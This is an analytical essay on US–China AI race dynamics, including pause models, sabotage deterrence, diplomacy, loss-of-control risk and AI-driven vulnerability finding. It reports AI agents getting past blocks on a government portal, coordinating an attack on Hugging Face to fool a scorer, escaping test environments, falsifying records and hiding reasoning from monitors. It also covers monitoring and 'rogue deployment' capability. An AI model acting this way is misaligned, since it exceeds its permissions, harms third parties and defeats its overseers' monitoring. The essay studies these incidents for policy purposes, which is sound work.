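When the gap and the uncertainty are both 0.1, B equals 1.5. The frontrunner then has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states pause or both race, 92 per cent if it alone races and 38 per cent if it alone pauses. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, which is more than the gap, so a frontrunner that pauses alone falls slightly behind.

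To decide whether to pause, each state compares its expected scores. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival when:

c > (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1

It pauses even against a racing rival when:

c > (sW / (1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1

If the winner takes everything, the thresholds in this example are:

| Cost of losing control (c) above which a state pauses | Frontrunner | Laggard |
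|---|---|---|
| If the rival also pauses | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Even if the rival races | 4.3 | 13.4 |

The laggard is much harder to persuade to pause, because it would probably lose a safe contest and gains more from a risky one. Both states race if c is below 2.8. Between 2.8 and 4.3, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. Above 4.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well.

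Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. With the same uncertainty and W still at 1, the size of the gap determines which are possible:

| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
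| 0.1 | c below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | c below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner can pause alone and still have a 62 per cent chance of winning, so it no longer needs to trust the laggard. But the laggard needs a higher c before it will join an agreement. So a larger lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to bring China into one.

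A smaller prize or a less predictable race favours pausing. If the gap is 0.1 and the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, both states are willing to pause together once c passes 1.7, and the frontrunner pauses alone once c passes 2.7. If W stays at 1 but uncertainty doubles to 0.2, these thresholds fall to 1.2 and 1.4.

When the winner takes everything, the ratio C/K in the expected-loss model equals c + 1, so the frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard if losing control is more than 5.3 times as bad as defeat. Many people who fear extinction would put the ratio far higher, but someone who thinks losing control is only twice as bad as defeat would race.

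Nobody can say which row of the table the United States and China are in, because Δ and σ have no real-world units. A lead of six months might be a gap of 0.05 or 0.5. "Pause" also has an unusual meaning in this model, where a state that pauses keeps competing with maximum safety and may still reach superintelligence first. It therefore gives up less than it would under the moratorium that Scher and colleagues want.

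### Why greater danger might not slow anyone

Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion from a model of the last stage of a race. Two states are close to launching AGI, and the first to launch takes most of the prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of building the system, π the chance that it is aligned, D the cost of disaster to each state and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

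Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both states lose (1 − π)D, because a misaligned AGI harms them equally whoever launches it. When a state asks whether it would rather lead or follow, that term disappears from the comparison. It launches to avoid coming second if:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D doesn't appear in this condition, so making the disaster ten times worse would not make either state wait, though it would lower the expected payoff from launching. That payoff is positive for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V falls between the two thresholds, the states are in what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state launches even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose even more by letting its rival launch.

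For a numerical example, let the system cost 1 to build and have an 85 per cent chance of being aligned, with no share for the follower:

| Smallest prize at which | Disaster costs each state 10 | Disaster costs each state 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A state launches to avoid coming second | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Launching is worthwhile for that state | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Launching is worthwhile for both states together | 4.7 | 8.2 |

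Doubling the damage from a disaster widens the suicide region but does not move the launch point. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of extinction, would slow a race unless it led governments to change what the winner gains or what a racer loses by launching unsafely.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state believes that its system has an 85 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75 per cent. If a disaster means a loss of 10 units, launching its own system in place of the rival's reduces the expected loss by 1 unit, which is as much as the system costs to build. The state would then launch even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, who say that they must stay at the frontier because others would be less careful.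 By the same formula, a state that thought its rival more careful than itself would have less reason to launch, but governments seldom think that.

Making the leader alone pay for an unsafe launch would keep the risk from cancelling out. Tan suggests that a regulator could require developers to place money in escrow before launching and forfeit it if they launched without an independent safety certificate. The payment would have to be 2D to make a developer as cautious as the two states' joint interest requires, because the disaster harms both. No company or government could deposit that much if the disaster is human extinction. Smaller payments would still raise the launch point, and Tan thinks they would work best against severe but survivable accidents.

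Under the formula, this payment is due only if the system is misaligned, whereas under the escrow scheme the money is forfeited whenever the certificate is missing. The two match only if certificates are reliable. No regulator could demand a deposit from both the United States and China, so liability is easier to apply to companies than to the race between states.

The alternative is to share the gains. In the example with a disaster cost of 10, launching early is no longer attractive if the follower is guaranteed 37.5 per cent of them. The launch point then rises to 4.7, the level that is best for the two states combined. With equal shares, neither state would have a reason to hurry. Tan proposes a windfall clause, an advance agreement to redistribute the profits. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, and a rival that expected this would keep racing. Sharing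 is more credible if it happens before anyone wins, for example through joint ownership or published research.

Tan is also cautious about monitoring. It can help if inspectors show that a rival is years from launching, because the leader can then take time over safety. But a laggard that learns the leader is weeks from launching may rush out an unsafe system.

### What separates the two models

The disagreement comes down to whether one side's restraint lowers the total chance of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does. With a gap and an uncertainty of 0.1, the chances are:

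| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Frontrunner races** | 13.9% | 15% |

If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, the risk falls from 15 to 9.3 per cent, because the frontrunner still wins 38 per cent of the time and its system is then safe. This reduction leads the frontrunner to pause once c is high enough.

In Tan's model, if one state waits, the other launches an equally risky system at the same moment. The risk is 15 per cent either way, so waiting doesn't reduce it. Tan assumes that alignment improves with research time, but his states choose between leading and following at a single instant, so waiting doesn't give anyone more time. He defends this by saying that Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe states deciding whether to enter a race, while he describes states already in one.

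The two results can be connected by varying the frontrunner's chance of still winning after it pauses alone. When that chance is 38 per cent, the frontrunner should pause if losing control is at least 5.3 times as bad as defeat. The threshold rises to about 36 times at 10 per cent and about 410 times at 1 per cent. At zero, the frontrunner should not pause however bad losing control would be, which is Tan's result. Someone who considers extinction a thousand times worse than defeat would still pause at 1 per cent.

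Tan's conclusion is therefore most convincing when two projects are nearly finished, equally risky and sure to launch. It is weaker when the leader has time to spare or a rival would slow down in response. A rival could slow down without any agreement. For instance, Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. In Gan's model, the other laboratories also slow down a little when one does, though he warns that they might not if the prize were of a different kind.

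The three models disagree, but in all of them making victory less valuable slows the race. In Gan's model, laboratories slow down when competition for the prize disappears. In Roussel's, states pause more readily when W is smaller, and in Tan's, states wait when the follower has a share. A promise to share benefits, or defences good enough to let the loser stay independent, could therefore slow a race even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

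### Sabotage as a deterrent

States can also try to make racing pointless by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this and opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI. It argues that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*), and warns that China might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack.

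Hendrycks and his co-authors call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence could first spy on the project, then hack it to spoil its training runs, and as a last resort attack its power supply or data centres. If every major power can do this and knows that the others can, none should expect its own attempt to succeed. They combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen American industry, so they don't want the United States to stop competing.

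A state has an obvious motive to stop a rival that is close to a decisive strategic advantage. The blogger thezvi adds in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend on how much AI it can run, even if nobody achieves full strategic dominance.

Sabotage could make restraint more stable even if it worked only sometimes. Suppose the threat of sabotage halved the speed advantage of racing in Roussel and colleagues' example but left the danger unchanged. The laggard would then join a pause once c passed 1.6, rather than 2.8.

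The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, so doing nothing keeps the peace. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes, relying on its spies' reports about research inside a data centre. From the outside, a bid for superintelligence may look much like training an ordinary commercial model.

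Whether a state attacks a rival's project depends heavily on how dangerous it believes the project is. Suppose it thinks sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as defeat. It should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 40 per cent chance of defeating it. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction will put that chance much lower and do nothing, so the threat of sabotage will not deter its rival. But if a government wrongly puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will attack a project that was no danger to it.

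Better security also weakens the threat of sabotage. If the rival protects its project so well that sabotage has only a one-in-five chance of working, attacking is not worthwhile in this example, however alarmed the state is. Parrack and Harjas want American laboratories to keep out foreign government hackers, but MAIM depends on those hackers having access. A state that suddenly hardened its data centres might be trying to prevent theft or preparing to race without interference. The AI 2040 plan avoids some of this uncertainty because the two governments would deliberately leave their compute vulnerable to each other.

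Even successful sabotage may only delay its victim, who could restore a spoiled model from a backup, move work to hidden sites and treat the attack as proof that the race was real. The delay would reduce the risk of losing control only if someone used it to do safety research or reach an agreement.

### Whether China is racing

In Roussel and colleagues' example, the state that is behind is the one that needs persuading, so an agreement depends heavily on how Beijing sees the danger. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but much of their evidence comes from Western researchers, American opinion polls and Western governments' safety institutes. China did sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

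Some Chinese companies have openly set ambitious goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but give less thought to superintelligence, which would explain why they pursue self-improving models without talking much about losing control of them. This is one observer's impression, though, and American companies also began by aiming for AGI.

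Company ambitions don't prove that the Chinese state is racing, and Rendall and colleagues found little sign that it is. State media have also published cautious views. In a China Daily interview, reprinted by Macau Post Daily as *Superintelligence development*, the interviewee distinguishes AGI, a tool with broad uses, from a superintelligence that people might not understand and that could turn out "super-malevolent". China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

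In September 2026, Chinese officials seemed more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. The day after Amodei called for slower development, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. He warned that hostile uses of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). China also rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering" about human extinction, according to the opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* in The Straits Times (2026).

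In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could put humanity's existence at risk if AI came to pursue aims that conflicted with what people expect of it. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understood "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

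If China's leaders share the journal's view, they see losing control as more harmful than their rejection of "fearmongering" in September suggested. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that could move China towards a joint pause, but in Tan's it would change nothing unless the rewards of winning changed too. The article is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up, because a country that is behind can gain from warning about the dangers of a race, particularly if the country ahead responds by slowing down first.

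Chinese companies are competing hard to build more capable AI, and some want it to improve itself. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States whatever the risk, as many American arguments for racing assume. A secret state project remains possible.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began discussing AI more seriously before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. American officials wanted to see whether to set up a channel of communication, even as they used export controls to slow China's progress, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). American media expected the talks to cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, though The Wire China noted that neither government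 had confirmed this. Afterwards Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

The United States and China took the first concrete steps during Xi's visit to Washington in September, when they set up a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some news reports compared to the nuclear hotline. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).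 The American name uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean that the two sides have agreed to negotiate about superintelligence.

Xi and Trump had different priorities. According to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and proposed joint work against its misuse. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. The talks produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

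Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few results of any kind.

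The two governments have announced no limits on the speed of AI research, the compute that companies may use or the size of the winner's prize. They also haven't announced any plan to let inspectors into each other's data centres. In terms of the race models, the talks may have built some trust, but they have not changed what either side would gain by racing.

The incident channel could still help prevent mistaken retaliation. If an important Chinese training run failed without explanation, Beijing could ask whether the United States was responsible. Washington would probably deny it either way, so a denial would be more useful with evidence, such as a warning that American laboratories had suffered the same fault.

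## How likely loss of control is, and whether more time reduces it

The case for slowing down depends more on how much slower development would reduce m, the chance of losing control, than on how large m is. Most published estimates are of m's size and come from surveys of AI researchers. The incidents of 2026 and the recent speed-up in AI research are better evidence of how more time would affect m, though that evidence is still incomplete.

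### Expert estimates

Both Rendall and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues rely on the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and her co-authors. Forty per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are much lower, often around 5 per cent. The two results are compatible because an AI system could seek power and fail, or take power without killing everyone.

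Roussel and colleagues also cite an earlier survey to support their estimate of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. That survey found a 31 per cent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They consider permanent loss of control more likely than extinction, so a figure between 5 and 31 per cent is reasonable. But they show no calculation for the 15 per cent figure, and they acknowledge that the surveys are subject to "significant model uncertainty".

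The choice of figure matters in their own model. In the winner-takes-all example with a gap and an uncertainty of 0.1, the frontrunner pauses against a racing rival once losing control is more than 4.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. That threshold would be 2.3 if the risk from racing were 5 per cent, and 11.7 if it were 31 per cent. A higher risk raises the threshold because the model assumes that states gain speed by giving up safety, so a frontrunner loses more by pausing alone when its rival gives up more safety.

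Surveys like these are weak evidence because building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check the forecasts against. The researchers also answered in 2023, before the incidents described below, and didn't estimate how much slowing down would help. Rose Hadshar, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, reviewed the evidence that year and thought it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

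### Whether a misaligned system would seek power

Much of the disagreement about m concerns what a misaligned system would do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the common view that it would probably seek power, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, it might then disempower humanity.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people. They also expect developers to build AI with open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", for which it can always use more resources, unlike a goal it can finish, such as "have fun tonight".

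Another objection is that AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently. Training might produce a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would need to plan, and that a system that can plan will recognise that power is useful. Even a system without plans might seek power out of habit if that had worked in training. They consider the argument credible but not established, and think settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

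### What OpenAI's agents did

Some evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models. Some exercises turned out to be impossible.

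Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By then the agents had learned to produce the hidden data without solving the exercises. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

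The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected. As Amodei points out, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a government system during a much more ordinary task, which the AI Incident Database describes as research into public spending on medicines. When Australia's Medicare statistics service repeatedly blocked the agent, it got round the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response (Coker,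 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the matter.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Amodei acknowledges less severe ones at Anthropic, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that agents have escaped from test environments at both Anthropic and Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

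### An early warning or an engineering fault

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. However, the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

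This suggests a fault that a more careful company could fix in weeks or months. But even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left seven, and a single agent set up the message board that the others joined. OpenAI was also judging its monitoring when it already knew what to look for.

Other findings point to a problem in the models themselves. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common, and the training reinforced some of the cheating. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but continued. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, but none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries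 from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Medicare case supports their view, since that agent's task had nothing to do with hacking.

The attack is also relevant to the argument about power-seeking. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might help the group. They did this only to get a passing score, which counts against the hope that a system with a modest goal will use modest means. But they showed no sign of wanting lasting control over anyone, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive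 people.

AI agents' attempts to hide what they do may be getting more sophisticated. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers cases up to spring 2026, includes 25 in which an agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. In July, agents falsified parts of their records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to notice, but the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

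METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. METR based this conclusion on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going against people trying to stop it, so the finding is stronger evidence that monitoring is needed than that a takeover is likely.

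People who work with the newest models disagree about whether those models can be made controllable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had reportedly been difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

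Those sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small minority. But some Anthropic researchers have expressed similar fears publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, said Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their alarm deserves some weight because they have seen models that outsiders cannot test. It is better evidence that m is high at the current speed than that slowing down would reduce m, because the insiders disagree about what would help.

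### How fast AI research is being automated

AI is helping companies build new models faster, which leaves less time for safety work. Amodei attributes the drastic speed-up since about the summer mainly to this help, and says the same process is starting across the industry. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which supports his account for at least one company.

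AI can also speed up safety research, so the effect on m depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Suppose a new generation of models used to take 12 months, which gave safety researchers 12 months to study each one. AI then halves the interval to six months and makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive. They now do the equivalent of nine months' work on each generation, a quarter less than before. If companies kept the interval at 12 months, the same researchers would do the equivalent of 18 months' work with the same AI help. Better AI research assistants can therefore make a delay more valuable, as long as companies let safety researchers use them during the delay.

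### Whether safety research can use the time

AI agents could do some of the safety research, and they might make quick progress on failures that people have already identified and can measure. Deciding which problems matter most may be harder to automate, because nobody can easily score the answer.

Even where there is a clear score, an AI may cheat to raise it. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to fool a scorer, and an automated alignment researcher might similarly find a method that improves the measurements without making a model safer. Someone would have to check for that, which takes time.

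Opponents of an early slowdown argue that researchers need more capable models to study alignment properly. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this argument. In it, hundreds of agents influenced one another and divided up the work, behavior that researchers could hardly have studied in the models of 2023. OpenAI is now using what it learned to train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from anyone without authority to give them.

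But learning from the incident took months. An agent left the first stray message on 12 May, OpenAI's security team received the alert that led to its main investigation 68 days later, and OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. Counting from the first message, a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic has adopted would have ended in May. A 90-day wait would have ended on 10 August, after the alert but before the reports. OpenAI could have been quicker if it had understood the early warnings, though a company hurrying to train its next model is more likely to miss such warnings.

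There is also evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for controlling them. OpenAI's monitoring relies on agents writing down their reasoning honestly, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this becomes common, a monitoring system that would have caught the July attack may miss a similar one by a later model. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic's researchers to keep safe.

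Both arguments can be right. Researchers may have needed models as capable as today's, and may now need time to study them before stronger ones arrive. That fits Amodei's view that a delay is worth more now than in 2023, but it doesn't show how much a delay would achieve. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement gives some support to Bostrom's assumption that risk would fall very quickly at the start of a pause, at least for faults that people already understand. Nobody has shown a comparable improvement for hidden reasoning, and according to Mills, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

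A government can still compare the risks when it is unsure whether more time helps. In the first example of the expected-loss model, slowing down cuts m from 15 to 5 per cent and the break-even ratio is 2.0. If there is only an even chance that slowing down works this well, and m otherwise stays at 15 per cent, the average m after slowing down is 10 per cent and the ratio rises to 3.7. If the chance is one in five, the ratio is 8.8. Doubt about safety research considerably weakens the case for slowing down for someone who thinks losing control would be three times as bad as defeat, but it doesn't change the choice for someone who thinks it would be a hundred times as bad.

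### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Time spent on alignment can also create a danger. An aligned system, in the narrow technical sense that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use, tries to do what its designers or users want. If they want to rule a country by force, it will help them. A would-be dictator can't carry out that plan with a system that ignores instructions, so solving alignment removes an obstacle to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma, although they regard it as a trade-off whose severity depends on the method and circumstances.

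To extend the first example, suppose that if people keep control of superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Cutting m from 15 to 5 per cent makes a controllable system more likely, which raises the overall chance of such misuse from 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. That one-point rise is much smaller than the ten-point fall in m. But if the methods that improved alignment also doubled the chance that someone misused a controllable system, the overall chance of misuse would rise to 19 per cent. The combined risk of losing control or suffering catastrophic misuse would then be 24 per cent, slightly more than the 23.5 per cent before the improvement. Someone who feared extinction more than dictatorship might still prefer the result.

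Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. OpenAI's new training could be an example. An agent that ignores unauthorised instructions is less likely to join a swarm, but outsiders may also find it harder to turn that agent against an owner who is misusing it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could reduce the risk of a takeover without increasing misuse. Robustness helps a model keep to its limits when users try to trick it, and AI control, which includes monitoring and containment, restricts what a system can do whatever its goals are. But these measures do little to restrain a company or government that can switch them off, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put particular emphasis on good governance.

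This trade-off complicates the proposal to share alignment methods with China. A method that made Chinese superintelligence less likely to escape control would also make it more useful to the Chinese government, so sharing the method could lower m but raise g, the chance of an American defeat. Sharing ways to contain and monitor AI might raise g less, but a government that could contain a dangerous system might also be more willing to build one.

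## What falling behind in defence would cost

Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligence, so estimates of m rest heavily on opinion. Estimates of g, the chance that a defensive lag ends in serious defeat, can draw on decades of experience with breaking into computers, fighting epidemics and hunting submarines. But those fields differ so much that a single value for g can mislead a government badly.

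### Attack time, defence time and lag

The harm from a lag depends on how long the attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a counter, and how far behind the defender starts. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use these times to ask whether the first power-seeking AGI could permanently disable a second one before it had protected itself. In their model, the attack succeeds if:

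Attack time < lag + defence time

A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses, because it started later. In one example, the defender is expected to start months after the attacker, while attack and defence each take days. The attacker, which is the first AGI, then has at least a 92 per cent chance of winning.

The same formula can apply to a country or a hospital: the longest lag a defender can survive is the time needed to prepare the attack minus the time needed to prepare the counter. If the attack takes ten months and the counter takes four, the defender can safely be up to six months behind. If the counter takes twelve months instead, the defender loses even from a level start and needs a head start of more than two months. A six-month lag could therefore be harmless against one threat and disastrous against another. The formula exaggerates how final a defeat is, since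 it allows only one attack, which either succeeds completely or fails, whereas a hospital can rebuild its computer systems after an attack.

The balance between attack and defence also shifts as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and hacking. In both models, extra investment by the two sides favoured attackers at first and defenders later.

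As a simplified example from hacking, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. Attackers can use any flaw they find that the defenders have not fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix a quarter of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
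| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools eventually leave attackers with few to exploit, but if they fix half or less, the tools never become good enough to help defence. In practice, two sides with similar AI models would often find the same flaws, which helps a defender that searches first.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, shows which of these steps holds defenders back. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software had the model from April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. Since October, other security professionals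 have been able to apply for access to Anthropic's most capable models.

Finding flaws turned out to be quick. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

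Experts disagree about how much of this required Mythos. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic itself says that public models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

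Fixing flaws has been much slower. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

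Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, often without an independent check. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws in all the reports. That share should rise, because some reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But many maintainers are volunteers, and by May, when a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

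Companies patched their own code faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the difference in speed suggests that having staff with the authority to change the code matters more than having the best model.

The backlog may also be less dangerous than it looks. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger listed 202.

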